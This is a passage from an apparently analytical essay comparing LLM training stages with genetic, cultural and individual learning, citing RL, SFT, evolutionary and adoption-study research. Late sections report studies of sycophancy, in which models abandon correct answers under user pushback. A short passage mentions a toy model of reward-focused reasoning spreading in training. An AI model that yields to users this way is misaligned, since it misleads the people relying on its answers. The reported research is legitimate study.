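Imitation-style training can also easily include explicit negative examples. *NFT* (2025) uses a likelihood loss and learns from both the model's right and wrong answers. *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) treats the pretraining loss as a policy objective with a built-in reward, then changes that reward to suppress some of the wrong tokens.

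SFT and RL also differ in where the answers come from, and this difference is harder to remove. In an older method called the Self-Taught Reasoner (STaR), which *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) compares with GRPO, the model writes responses, the developer discards the failures, and the model trains on the rest with the ordinary next-token loss. In the example, two-thirds of the surviving answers would be B and one-third C. The gradient would be (−0.70, +0.47, +0.23), which is the RL gradient divided by 0.3. So with the same loss, SFT points in the same direction as RL once the model's own correct answers replace the demonstrator's.

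*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves in general that averaging over successful attempts alone gives the gradient of the logarithm of the success rate, while standard RL gives the gradient of the success rate itself. The two gradients differ only in size on a single prompt, but they differ more over many prompts because the logarithm gives extra weight to prompts on which the model rarely succeeds. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) starts with GRPO, an RL algorithm, and simplifies it with a pass-or-fail reward until its gradient has the form of the SFT gradient on the model's own samples.

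A developer can run something very like RL with the SFT loss by changing who produces the responses and keeping only the successes. This favors separating the stages by source rather than by loss.

The equivalence holds for average gradients, but methods based on them perform differently in practice. According to *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a blog post that describes itself as speculative, repeated SFT on a model's own successes works less well than policy gradients. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, however, reports better results than GRPO from a method that averages over successes and subtracts a baseline. How the gradient is estimated evidently matters, but neither result contradicts the point about source.

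### How much information arrives

In *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), John Schulman and other researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines estimate that policy-gradient RL provides on the order of one bit of information per episode, meaning one response and its feedback. They estimate that supervised learning provides a number of bits per episode on the order of the number of tokens.

The gap is small for a single short answer. One demonstration of C, to which the model gave a 10% probability, carries about 3.3 bits. A pass-or-fail mark carries about 0.88 bits when the model succeeds 30% of the time, and only 0.08 bits when it succeeds 1% of the time.

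Thinking Machines tested a consequence of this estimate with *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which freezes a model's weights and trains a small add-on to each weight matrix. The rank sets the add-on's size. They trained Llama 3.1 8B with RL on about 10,000 mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each, which gives about 320,000 bits at one bit per attempt. Rank-1 add-ons, the smallest possible, have about 3 million adjustable numbers in total, and they did as well as training all the weights. In SFT, small add-ons matched full training at first and then fell behind, apparently because they had reached their capacity.

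This is good evidence that RL and SFT differ in how much information they supply. The comparison isn't exact, because the datasets differed and an adjustable number can hold more than one bit. The result is also relevant to premise 3, because keeping RL's changes in a separate store didn't measurably reduce performance on these tasks.

The speculative blog post observes that RL, despite providing few bits of information, can produce strong gains within ten steps, which pretraining practically never does. Its explanation is that nearly all of RL's bits concern success at the task, while most of the many bits in next-token prediction concern other things, such as the exact wording of a sentence. The same account implies that RL depends heavily on the earlier stages, because a model that almost never succeeds gets the same mark on almost every attempt and has hardly anything to learn from. Developers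 therefore use midtraining to teach the model behaviour close to what they want before RL. On this view, RL could not teach a model English from scratch, but it can quickly make a model that already knows English better at solving problems.

Source and amount usually go together, but on-policy distillation, which developers use to merge specialist models, separates them. *Rethinking Supervision Scaling in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) gives the formula by which the teacher model scores every token that the student model writes:

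log(teacher's probability / student's probability)

If the teacher gives a token a 50% chance and the student gave it 10%, the score is about +1.6 and training makes the token more likely. If the percentages are reversed, the score is about −1.6. The student learns from situations that arise in its own attempts, as in RL, but it gets feedback on every token, as in SFT, and the teacher sets the standard. Whether this is social or individual learning depends on which of these features is used to classify it. By the source test, it is closest to preference optimization, because another model scores what the student wrote.

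### Selection and copying

The example suggests a comparison with evolution. RL looks like selection among variants that the model produces itself, and SFT looks like copying a variant from someone else. For RL, there is an equation to check this against. In evolutionary game theory, the *replicator equation* describes how the share of each variant in a population changes:

rate of change of a variant's share = its share × (its payoff − the average payoff)

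*Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) compares the replicator equation with the softmax policy gradient, which has an additional factor of the answer's own probability. This factor changes the outcome even for A, B and C. Under the replicator equation, B and C grow at the same proportional rate because they have the same payoff, so B stays twice as common as C and they finish at two-thirds and one-third. Under the policy gradient, B takes over. RL of this kind is therefore selection with an added advantage for answers that are already common. This is a little like following the majority in a culture, except that the majority consists of the model's own previous habits.

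The bonus also makes rare answers slow to recover. Hennes and colleagues used a coin-matching game in which the opponent played heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails after that. By then, the policy gradient had made tails so unlikely that its probability rose only slowly after the switch, especially when the game included a third, useless move. Hedge, an algorithm closely related to the replicator equation, adapted quickly.

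Barzdukas and colleagues note that one can recover the replicator equation exactly with the *natural gradient*, which measures the size of a step by how much the output probabilities change. So how closely RL resembles selection depends partly on the update rule, which the objection says all stages share.

Selection can't favour a variant that never appears. In a group of eight responses, the chance that none is C is 43%. If there were a fourth correct answer with a probability of one in a million, RL would probably never sample it, whereas a single demonstration would raise its logit by almost the maximum amount. Acerbi and Mesoudi's distinction applies here. RL on one prompt, like biased transmission, needs existing variety to work on, while SFT can bring in something new from outside.

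The comparison with selection is looser for a whole model than for a single question. The responses to different prompts all come from the same weights, so rewarding a habit on one task can make it more common on another. *Physics of RL*, a post by an alignment researcher, includes this effect in a toy model of how a habit of reasoning about reward might spread during training. The equations roughly resemble replicator dynamics, except that habits also transfer between tasks and the skill that goes with a habit improves as the model uses it. Under selection alone, a gene's spread on one island doesn't make it spread on the next, and the gene itself doesn't improve. The toy model is untested, as its author stresses, but both additions are plausible for neural networks, and both make RL look more like a person practising than a population evolving.

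This is good news for the pairing of RL with individual learning, which never needed a population.

### Reinforcement learning during pretraining

Until recently, the use of rewards still distinguished some stages from others. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (Dong, Dong and colleagues, 2025) blurs that distinction by having a model reason before it predicts the next token of ordinary text and rewarding correct predictions. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) does the same with the next segment of text, so developers can run RL on a large corpus without paying anyone to label it. *RLP* (2025) applies a GRPO-style objective to web pages and academic papers, and gives frequent rewards without a program to check answers.

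These methods show that a stage's name doesn't determine how the model is trained. Pretraining can use RL, just as SFT can train on the results of trial and error. But they also show why it is useful to distinguish source from loss. When a model reasons its way to the next line of a textbook, it produces the reasoning itself, but its success is measured against what a person wrote. A student who covers up the next line of a proof and tries to work it out similarly learns partly from the book and partly from the attempt.

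## Whether genes, culture and individual learning really use different mechanisms

The objection's first premise is that genes, culture and individual learning work by different mechanisms in people. The premise is weak for culture and individual learning but much stronger for genes. A student who checks a guess against the textbook uses the same brain to learn from the book and from the attempt. If culture and individual learning share a mechanism and still count as separate, a shared optimizer can't show by itself that the training stages are one channel.

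### Learning from others and learning alone

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes, in *What's Social About Social Learning?* (2012), argues that animals, including people, learn from others through the same mechanisms they use to learn alone. She thinks these mechanisms are associative, which means they store information for the long term by linking one event to another. For example, a rat that hears a tone before each electric shock links the two and comes to fear the tone.

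Part of Heyes's evidence is a survey of 62 primate species, which found that species good at social learning also tended to be good at learning alone, even after allowing for brain volume and body mass. But separate mechanisms might have evolved side by side, so she puts more weight on differences between individuals of the same species. Pigeons that quickly learned to unplug a test tube by watching another pigeon also quickly worked out for themselves how to get into a seed box. This is better evidence, although a more alert pigeon might do well at both tasks even if the tasks used different mechanisms.

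Animals that live mostly alone can also learn from others. Four red-footed tortoises failed to find their way around a fence to some food, while four others that had watched a trained tortoise succeeded, and tended to turn the same way it had. Natural selection would have had little reason to give a solitary species special machinery for copying its neighbours. (Eight tortoises is not many, and Heyes would like to know more about their earlier social lives.)

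The most direct tests look for signs of associative learning. A rat that learns to fear a tone paired with shocks fears it less if shocks also arrive without the tone, because the tone then predicts them less well. Cook, Press, Dickinson and Heyes looked for the same pattern in human imitation. People automatically tend to copy hand movements they see, and this tendency weakens when they practice closing a hand whenever they see another hand open. All participants got the same amount of this practice, but half also made the movements on extra trials with no moving hand to watch. Those participants learned significantly less from the practice, as expected if imitation depends on how well one event predicts another.

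The evidence from rats, which learn food preferences by smelling other rats' breath, is weaker. The original study did not find two of the expected signs of association. A later experiment, reported only in an unpublished doctoral thesis, found both when the rats had been exposed to the competing food five times beforehand instead of once.

According to Heyes, social learning is social because of its input. She compares learning to digestion, which handles food the same way however the animal obtained it. Perception, attention and motivation supply the input for learning, and evolution or experience can tune them to other animals. Zenaida doves from a colony that fed together peacefully learned best from other doves. Doves from a colony whose members fought over food learned better from grackles, a different species that they fed alongside. The colonies did not differ genetically, so the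 doves had probably learned which birds to watch.

Heyes adds that none of this counts against culture as an inheritance system. A dual inheritance theorist can therefore accept that social and individual learning share a mechanism, and Heyes cites Richerson and Boyd as people whose view is compatible with this.

However, Heyes's 2012 definition of social learning excludes teaching and anything learned through language. The women on Yasawa Island presumably learned most of their food taboos by being told, and pretraining corpora consist largely of language. Evidence about pigeons and hand movements doesn't settle how people learn through language. Brandl, Mace and Heyes (2023) partly extend the argument in *The cultural evolution of teaching*. They hold that children learn to teach by taking part in teaching, using general abilities such as reinforcement learning, and have no set of inborn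 adaptations specifically for it.

### The case for evolved social learning

Other researchers think that evolution has fitted humans for learning from each other. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture* points out that children are better at social learning than other apes. They pick up norms eagerly, point at things to find out their names, and accept ideas they can't check, such as "oxygen" and "god". The psychologists György Gergely and Gergely Csibra, quoted in *Human Teaching and Cumulative Cultural Evolution*, go further and credit learners with "specialized cognitive devices" for working out what a demonstration is meant to convey. Such devices would have become useful once human culture contained many practices whose purpose an observer couldn't see.

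Much of this also fits Heyes's account. A child who follows a pointing finger receives different input from one who ignores it, and Heyes accepts that children have unusually strong social motivation, though she suspects that adults partly create it by rewarding children for copying them. *The human life history* allows that social and individual learning may share cognitive resources extensively. The disagreement is over whether evolution shaped only what children notice and care about, or also how they interpret and store it. Gergely and Csibra's devices would affect interpretation and storage, so if they exist, premise 1 is partly right about culture.

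### Imitation as a kind of reward

*The actions of others act as a pseudo-reward to drive imitation* (Najar, Bonnet and colleagues, 2020) tested how people combine copying with trial and error. Participants chose repeatedly between two abstract symbols, one of which was more likely to win a point (70% against 30% in the first experiment, 60% against 40% in the second). Between their own choices, they sometimes saw which symbol another player picked, but never whether it won. They believed this player was a fellow participant, but a computer made the choices. It picked the better symbol 80% of the time when simulating a skilled demonstrator and 20% of the time when simulating an unskilled one.

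The researchers compared several models of what a demonstration does to the person watching. It might do nothing. It might give the next choice a temporary nudge. The learner might build a separate picture of what the demonstrator prefers and consult it when choosing. Or the demonstration might directly raise the value that the learner gives to the symbol. In the last model, the learner keeps a running value for each symbol and has two ways to update it:

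after their own choice: new value = old value + a × (reward − old value)

after a demonstration: new value = old value + b × (1 − old value)

The two rules are the same except that the demonstration takes the place of a reward of 1. Suppose the old value is 0.4, a is 0.3 and b is 0.1. Winning with the symbol raises its value to 0.58, and seeing someone else choose it raises it to 0.46.

With a skilled demonstrator, the pseudo-reward model best fit the choices of an estimated 90% of the 24 people in the first experiment. In the second, which had 44 participants in all, it best fit nearly everyone in the group that saw a skilled demonstrator. With an unskilled demonstrator, the model in which demonstrations have no effect fit best. In a third experiment, with 302 people, changing odds and the recorded choices of real players, the pseudo-reward model again fit best, but for a smaller share of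 people (53%). A demonstration also still affected the second choice after it, which a temporary nudge can't explain.

This closely resembles rewriting SFT as reinforcement learning, where a demonstrated response earns a reward of 1. But that rewriting is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism, because the shared gradient formula fits almost any training method. Najar and colleagues' model had rivals that might have predicted people's choices better, and did when the demonstrator was bad. The result is therefore evidence that people can learn from others and from their own rewards by one rule, at least in a task with two options and a single step. It doesn't show that they learn a language or a religion that way.

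People did not treat the two sources equally. In all three experiments, a was larger than b, even though the skilled demonstrator chose better than the participants did. Najar and colleagues suggest that learners also adjust b as they go, trusting a demonstrator more if the demonstrator tends to agree with what they already believe. A model with this feature fitted the first two experiments even better. So learners can use the same update rule for both sources but weight them differently, and those weights can change with experience.

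Other people can also change what a learner finds rewarding. *Cultural Incentive Learning* describes an experiment in which children aged three to five received a plastic disc for correct answers. At first the discs did not affect their performance, but after the children had watched others being given discs, the discs worked as a reward. Culture supplied part of the standard for judging the children's own trial and error, much as human raters do when developers train a reward model.

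### What a dopamine drug affects

Choices alone can't show whether the brain uses the same mechanism for individual and social learning, and brain studies have produced conflicting results. Some linked individual learning to the striatum, a region rich in the chemical messenger dopamine, and social learning to other areas. Others found that both involve the dopamine system.

Rybicki, Sowden and colleagues (2022), in *Dopaminergic challenge dissociates learning from primary versus secondary sources of information*, noted that studies that found separate mechanisms for social and individual learning had usually made social information secondary. Participants learned mainly from their own results, and a less conspicuous cue showed them what other people had chosen. The social and individual information therefore differed in importance as well as in source.

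To separate these, the researchers made social information secondary for one group and primary for the other. The first group chose between a blue box and a green box, and a thin red frame marked the more popular choice among four earlier players. The second group saw the earlier players' choice first, as a large red box, and the feedback showed directly whether following it had been correct. Each participant played once after taking haloperidol, which blocks one type of dopamine receptor, and once after a placebo.

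Haloperidol affected learning from the primary source, whether social or individual, to a similar extent in both groups. It had no detectable effect on learning from the secondary source. The main analysis covers only 31 people and one drug, so there could still be social learning mechanisms that haloperidol doesn't affect. But the result offers a good explanation of why earlier studies disagreed, and it weakens the case for separate mechanisms. If premise 1 is true, it must be mainly because of genes.

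### When natural selection follows a gradient

Natural selection can follow a gradient under some conditions, even though it doesn't compute one. In *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020) analysed a very simple kind of evolution, in which a program mutates a network by adding a small random number to every weight. The program keeps any mutation that lowers the loss. It sometimes keeps one that raises the loss, but less often the larger the increase.

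A single weight is enough to show why this amounts to gradient descent. Suppose the loss rises with a slope of 2 as the weight increases, and each mutation moves the weight up or down by 0.01 with equal chance. A downward move lowers the loss, so the program always keeps it. An upward move raises the loss by 0.02, and at a moderate strength of selection the program keeps it 98% of the time. On average, the weight moves by

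½ × (−0.01) + ½ × 98% × (+0.01) = −0.0001

which is downhill. With a slope of 4, the program keeps 96% of the upward moves, and the average becomes −0.0002. Doubling the slope doubles the movement, exactly as in gradient descent. In general, Whitelam and colleagues prove that for very small mutations

average change in the weights = −(β × σ² / 2) × gradient of the loss

where σ² is the variance of the mutations and β measures how strictly the program rejects harmful ones. If fitness takes the place of loss and the sign changes, selection climbs the gradient of fitness.

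They checked this on a network with eight hidden layers and 7,489 adjustable numbers. Averaged over 100 runs, evolution produced almost the same network as gradient descent. Individual runs varied around the average, and the match failed when the mutations were too large. The match also does not extend to more elaborate schemes in which populations of networks interact or mutations alter a network's structure. In *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD*, Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic also derive an equivalence that holds in a limiting case.

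Biological evolution resembles gradient descent less than Whitelam and colleagues' program does. A similar proof for natural selection requires several assumptions, none of which is wholly true.

| What the equivalence needs | What happens in nature |
|---|---|
| A given genome always has the same fitness | Fitness depends on the environment and on what other organisms do |
| A genome is a fixed number of continuous quantities | DNA consists of discrete letters, and genomes change in length |
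| Mutations are equally likely in every direction | Some mutations are likelier than others |
| Mutations are vanishingly small | Mutations are finite, though most are small compared with the genome |
| Each mutation spreads or dies out before the next arises, or the whole population mixes its genes | Many mutations spread at once, and populations split into species |

Changes in a trait's fitness matter most over long periods. If predators and prey each become faster in response to the other, selection may favor speed in both for a million years without either getting better at catching or escaping the other. A network trained on a fixed set of examples has a simpler task, because the examples don't change as it improves.

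Some genes even spread by harming the organisms that carry them. A group of mouse genes known as the t haplotype in effect poisons the sperm that lack it. Mice that carry it produce fewer healthy sperm, but the sperm with the t haplotype fertilise more than the expected half of the eggs. Selection favours these genes even though they leave the mouse worse off, so selection isn't climbing the gradient of the mouse's fitness.

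The proofs also cover only the average direction of change, not the noise around it. In SGD, the noise comes from training on a sample of the data at each step, and an unusual batch can push many weights off course together, whereas random mutations push each weight independently.

Even where the assumptions hold, the equivalence is less surprising than it sounds. If mutations are tiny and favour no direction, only the slope can give the average change a direction. Almost any process that tries small changes and prefers the better ones would follow the gradient on average.

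A defender of premise 1 must therefore choose what "mechanism" means. On a loose reading, any processes that follow a gradient on average share a mechanism. Selection would then sometimes share one with ordinary training, which is the sort of parallel Buckman relies on, and it would no longer be clear that genes differ from learning. On the strict reading, which is more natural, copying and mutating DNA is nothing like changing the connections between neurons, so premise 1 is right about genes. But the strict reading doesn't help show that culture and individual learning use different mechanisms, because the evidence for a common learning process in people concerns the process itself and not just its average direction.

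### Separate and shared stores in people

Genes and learning are also stored separately, in DNA and in the brain. Learning can affect the genes of later generations only indirectly, by helping some people have more surviving children than others. Inheritance of acquired traits is not a main route of genetic evolution, though biologists haven't ruled out every form of it.

Culture and individual learning both change the same brain, so there is an ordinary risk that what people learn on their own will overwrite what they learned from others. Someone who learns a recipe from a parent and then improves it by experiment may no longer remember the original. Books and recordings can preserve the original, but it affects the cook only after they read or hear it.

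The objection therefore depends on the boundary between genes and learning. It is strongest against mappings that pair pretraining with genes and rely on the fact that later experience doesn't change the genome. It gives little reason to reject a mapping that pairs pretraining and SFT with social learning, and RL with individual learning, because people also store the results of both kinds of learning in the same brain and quite possibly use the same learning processes for both.

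Developers keep a copy of the pretrained weights, which fine-tuning leaves untouched, and can start again from it as often as they like. This gives the genetic pairing some support, because a person's genome also stays the same as the person learns. But the saved copy has no further influence on the fine-tuned model, whereas DNA remains active in the body throughout life.

The parallel between RL and individual learning has a different weakness. People's own discoveries die with them unless others learn them, usually incompletely. When RL changes a model's weights, every copy of those weights has the full change without having to learn it from another copy, and any later training stage starts from the changed weights. RL resembles individual learning in where its information comes from, but its results are inherited more faithfully than culture is. Storing the results of every stage in the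 same weights makes the stages less like their human counterparts in this respect, because developers can copy the weights. This difference has nothing to do with the optimizer.

### Giving a network two mechanisms

Two researchers used small networks to build the separation that ordinary training lacks. Their method, evolutionary conditioning, puts gradient descent inside a loop of mutation and selection. Each generation begins as slightly mutated copies of the best networks from the one before. Every network then trains by gradient descent, and its score after training determines its chances of reproducing, but its offspring inherit the weights it had before training. What a network learns can therefore help it reproduce but never passes directly to its descendants. Several earlier attempts to combine evolution and learning had passed on the trained weights, which is closer to how developers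 train language models.

In one task, a network had to keep a pole upright for up to 1,000 time steps by pushing the platform under it. Gradient descent alone and evolution alone both produced networks that lasted the full 1,000. After 2,000 generations with the two combined, a network tested before any training of its own lasted about 5 steps. An untrained network lasted about 7, so evolution appeared to have achieved nothing.

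However, given the same random positions and speeds, the evolved network pushed in the same direction, left or right, as the successful networks more often than chance would predict.

In the second task, networks learned the properties of plants and animals (a canary can fly, for example). Their performance before training again did not improve, this time over 4,000 generations, but evolution made them learn faster. The average number of passes through the data needed to exceed 99% accuracy fell from 1,597 without evolution to 148 by the end.

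Evolution had selected the networks for how well they did after 100 passes through the same data, so the result isn't evidence that they would learn an unfamiliar task faster. The whole process also used far more computation than it saved. Still, the outcome is quite unlike that of pretraining, which gives a language model a lot of knowledge before fine-tuning. The evolved networks inherited a readiness to learn but almost no ability, which is close to Patel's picture of what the genome supplies.

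With gradient descent alone, the networks learned to tell plants from animals first and birds from fish later. With evolution alone, which used mutation and selection on the weights and no gradients, they learned in the same order. With the combined method, they learned to make the broad and narrow distinctions at about the same time. This bears directly on the objection because, in this one small task, replacing the update rule didn't change the order of learning, but adding a second loop with its own line of inheritance did.

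Both loops in that experiment adjusted the same connections in the network. They stayed separate because the researchers kept the inherited weights and discarded the trained ones at the end of each generation. Developers of language models, however, usually start each stage from the trained weights of the previous one.

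## Swapping fine-tuning data between pretrained models

Nobody can tell from a finished model's weights which training stage made which change, but researchers can still apply the separate variation test by changing one stage while keeping the others fixed. People who study human families use a version of this test because most parents give their children both genes and an upbringing.

### What adoption studies separate

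Adopted children get their genes from one set of parents and their upbringing from another. Oskarsson, Dawes and Lindgren (2017), in *It Runs in the Family*, used this to study why the children of Swedish political candidates are more than twice as likely as other people to run for office. With records on about 10,000 adoptees, they estimated

chance of running = α₀ + α₁ × (birth parent ran) + α₂ × (adoptive parent ran)

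where each bracket is 1 if the parent ran and 0 if not. α₁ covers genes and conditions in the womb, and α₂ covers influences after birth. The two were about equal, and their sum roughly matched the resemblance between parents and children in families without adoption.

The method works only if, among other things, agencies do not place children with families like the ones they came from, and what happens to a child before the adoption does not matter much. Most of the Swedish children moved to their new homes when they were between 3 and 12 months old.

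The answer also varies with who is in the sample. In *Like parent, like child*, a Swedish study of voter turnout, factors before birth explained a third of the overall resemblance between parents and children, and upbringing explained two-thirds. But upbringing explained all of it among 18-year-olds living with parents who always voted or never did, while factors before birth explained all of it among 50-year-olds who had left home and whose parents voted inconsistently. *Diversity and its causes* recounts the geneticist Richard Lewontin's general point that such shares depend on which genotypes and environments a study includes. Adoption studies tend to include a narrow range of homes. Sweden has more people who want to adopt than children to place, so agencies can look for "relatively ideal environments", as the psychiatrist Kenneth Kendler told VCU News (2015). If the homes are all similar,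 upbringing will seem to matter less than it does.

Experiments on language models can avoid the placement problem completely, because researchers can copy a pretrained model and give each copy different fine-tuning data.

### The cross-tuning experiment

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) swapped fine-tuning data between two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, to find the origin of cognitive biases, which are systematic departures from rational judgement. OLMo's developers had originally fine-tuned it on Tulu-2, a fairly conversational dataset. T5's developers had used Flan, which collects single questions and answers from over 1,000 language tasks. Itzhak and colleagues fine-tuned each model on each dataset separately. They repeated each of the four combinations with three random seeds, which determine chance details such as the order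 of the examples, and tested the 12 resulting models for 32 biases.

To score a bias, they compared a model's answers to two versions of a question. In one test of anchoring, the model plays a manager who must decide what share of some testing equipment to allocate to a new protocol. One version simply asks for the share. The other first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than 74%, a number that should make no difference. In simplified form, the score is

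(answer with the anchor − answer without it) / the larger of the two answers

A model whose answer is 50% without the anchor and 70% with it scores about 0.29. A score of zero means no bias, and a negative score means the answer moved away from the anchor. Most biases had 1,000 test cases each.

These are the average scores over three seeds for three of the biases:

| | OLMo + Tulu-2 | OLMo + Flan | T5 + Tulu-2 | T5 + Flan |
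|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief bias (judging arguments by how believable they are) | −0.20 | −0.23 | +0.08 | +0.10 |
| Framing effect | +0.52 | +0.47 | +0.13 | +0.11 |
| Loss aversion | +0.19 | −0.09 | +0.17 | −0.02 |

Belief bias and framing follow the pretrained model. Loss aversion follows the fine-tuning data.

To compare the overall patterns, Itzhak and colleagues treated each model's 32 scores as the coordinates of a point and looked at which points lay close together. They grouped the models first by pretrained model and then by fine-tuning data, and calculated a *silhouette score* for each grouping. If a is a model's average distance from the others in its group and b its average distance from those in the other group, its silhouette is

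(b − a) / the larger of a and b

The silhouette score for a grouping is the average over all the models. It is 1 for groups that are perfectly tight and far apart, and about 0 for meaningless groups. Grouping by pretrained model had a silhouette score of 0.104, and grouping by fine-tuning data had one of 0.028, which was not significantly better than shuffled labels. A second analysis gave each model a separate result for each of 200 scenarios per bias, and the silhouette scores were 0.066 for pretrained model and 0.034 for fine-tuning data, both significant. An algorithm that sorted the models into two groups without labels split them by pretrained model, with two exceptions.

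### How large the effect is

Itzhak and colleagues' claim on their project page that pretraining "overwhelmingly determines" a model's bias pattern is too strong. A silhouette of 0.104 means that a typical model was only about 12% further from models with the other pretraining than from models with its own. The published averages also show a small gap: combinations with the same pretrained model but different data differ by about 0.10 per bias, compared with about 0.12 for those with the same data but different pretrained models.

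Chance also had a large effect. The standard deviation across seeds was about 0.10 on average, and for some biases it was far higher. The three OLMo models trained on Tulu-2 scored −0.53, −0.44 and +0.27 on status quo bias, although their general knowledge scores were almost identical. Averaging over three seeds removes only part of this noise.

The belief bias result is more convincing than the overall pattern because the contrast is large and appeared in every seed. Before fine-tuning, both models had belief bias scores close to zero (0.04 for OLMo and −0.03 for T5). The same fine-tuning data then moved them in opposite directions. Itzhak and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning brings out biases already created in pretraining. The bias may also come from the combination of the two stages, with neither containing it alone. In either case, the pretrained models responded differently to identical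 fine-tuning, as one would expect if pretraining acts like a genome.

### Other explanations

The experiment may have favoured pretraining by limiting what fine-tuning could do. To save computation, Itzhak and colleagues cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000 and trained LoRA add-ons instead of the pretrained weights. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) reports that LoRA, in its usual form, preserves more of a model's earlier abilities than training all the weights. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024), Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues found that LoRA preserved more even when the two methods did equally well on the new task, although some settings reversed the result. Thinking Machines found that LoRA matches full training in most post-training, but that result concerns how well a model learns, not how much of its earlier behaviour remains.

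Itzhak and colleagues used large add-ons to come closer to full training, but their averaged scores correlated only moderately with those of the developers' fully fine-tuned versions (0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5). The table's contrast in the framing effect does not hold for the developers' versions, which scored 0.35 for OLMo and 0.44 for T5, but the contrast in belief bias is even larger, at −0.32 and +0.50.

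LoRA also makes the main experiment a poor test of premise 3, that all stages write to the same store. It freezes the pretrained weights, so fine-tuning could not overwrite them. A smaller comparison is more relevant to the objection because it used six publicly released models that other groups had fine-tuned by updating all the weights. Three started from Llama-2-7B and three from Mistral-7B, and each was fine-tuned on either Tulu-2 or ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations. The silhouette score was 0.096 when the models were grouped by pretrained model and 0.014 when they were grouped by fine-tuning data.

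This replication has its own weaknesses. There are only ten ways to divide six models into two groups of three, so even a perfect split by pretrained model would happen by chance one time in ten. A single team had fine-tuned all three Mistral models and none of the Llama ones, so any effect of that team's training recipe would look like an effect of pretraining.

The fine-tuning datasets also overlap. *Camels in a Changing Climate* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports that 100,000 of Tulu-2's 326,154 examples come from Flan and 114,046 come from ShareGPT. In both comparisons, about a third of Tulu-2 came from the dataset it was compared with. This overlap makes fine-tuning data look less important, just as similar homes would make upbringing look less important in an adoption study.

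OLMo and T5 differ in design as well as pretraining data. OLMo uses causal masking throughout, so each token can draw only on the tokens before it, while T5 has a separate component that reads the whole prompt in both directions. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), a survey, lists causal masking as a source of biases about order that do not come from the data. Byrnes maps a model's design to the genome and its pretraining to lifetime learning, so swapping OLMo for T5 changes both at once. Llama-2 and Mistral are much more alike in design, so design is less likely to explain the whole effect.

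### Swaps on other traits

A study of Bengali sentiment classifiers, *How do datasets, developers, and models affect biases in a low-resourced language?* (2025), crossed several pretrained models with many fine-tuning datasets and found that both the model and the dataset affected bias. One dataset gave a multilingual model a consistent bias towards Indian identities and a Bengali model a consistent bias towards Bangladeshi ones. With other datasets, the direction of a single model's bias depended on the dataset. The model pretrained on Bengali also changed more easily than the multilingual one. Similarly, in the cross-tuning experiment, the choice of fine-tuning data changed OLMo's overall pattern more visibly than T5's. So the contribution of each stage varies, as it does in the turnout study.

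Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, kept the pretrained model the same and compared different routes through later training. They studied sycophancy, the tendency to give way to a user who disagrees without offering new evidence. In each test, they supplied the model's first answer to a moral question, then had the user either push back or make a neutral remark. Across 30 series of models, the tendency was usually present before post-training, but which questions a model gave way on depended mostly on its later training. When they predicted those questions for Tülu-3 8B, using its own checkpoint after preference optimization removed 85% of the remaining error, while using a model trained differently from the same pretrained model removed 19%.

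This doesn't contradict the cross-tuning result, because Huang and Cai never gave different pretrained models the same later training. But it suggests that pretraining matters more to how biased a model is on average than to where the bias appears. The silhouette scores fit this idea, since pretraining's advantage shrank when Itzhak and colleagues compared individual scenarios.

The strongest evidence for the influence of later training comes from comparing models before and after it. Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, added misleading cues to multiple-choice questions, such as a user's remark that a wrong answer seemed right. The pretrained Llama-3.1-8B switched from the right answer to the suggested one 11 times, and the instruction-tuned version did so about 5,950 times. Three of the other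 four model families showed a similar jump. Such comparisons can't rule out an influence from pretraining, since OLMo and T5 showed almost no belief bias until fine-tuning brought out opposite biases. But Gupta and colleagues found only weak traces of the cue-induced biases in the pretrained models' internal activations.

The exception was Qwen-2.5-7B, whose pretrained version gave in more often than its instruction-tuned one (5,580 times against about 3,680). Earlier instruction-tuned Qwen models had helped filter its pretraining data and written some of it. Gupta and colleagues suggest this may be the cause but could not test it. If they are right, a tendency from earlier models' fine-tuning reached a later model through its pretraining data, which is much closer to cultural transmission than to genetic inheritance.

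Studies comparing models before and after post-training have produced conflicting results on where political traits originate. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) traces geopolitical bias in seven pairs of models to post-training. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) found political stances already present in most pretrained models.

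### Stage or quantity

The swaps show that researchers can assign effects to separate stages even when gradient descent carries out all of them. A defender of the objection can reply that pretraining has a large effect simply because it uses so much more data. Tulu-2's examples average 1,097 tokens, for a total of about 360 million, while Llama-2's pretraining used 2 trillion, roughly 5,600 times as many. Replacing most of the data within a single stage would also matter more than replacing a tiny part of it, but that wouldn't make the two parts separate channels.

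*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposes a theory that treats a model as a compressed version of all its training data. Adding a little more data changes the model's fit to each earlier dataset in inverse proportion to that dataset's size. The paper compares this to springs joined end to end, where the stiffest stretches least. If pretraining used a thousand times as much data as fine-tuning, the fit to the pretraining data would change a thousandth as much as the fit to the fine-tuning data. The theory pools the datasets and ignores their order, so if it were the full explanation, pretraining would dominate because of its size, and coming first would make no difference.

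In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) tested whether order matters. They made copies of a partly pretrained OLMo-2-1B and varied only the last 500 million tokens of pretraining, about 1% of the total. They trained one copy on ordinary web text and another on safety material, which consisted of harmful requests, unsafe draft answers and critiques of them. All the copies then went through identical SFT and preference optimization. After SFT, the web and safety copies refused harmful requests about equally often. Preference optimization then reduced the refusal rate by 32 percentage points in the web copy but only 24 in the safety copy.

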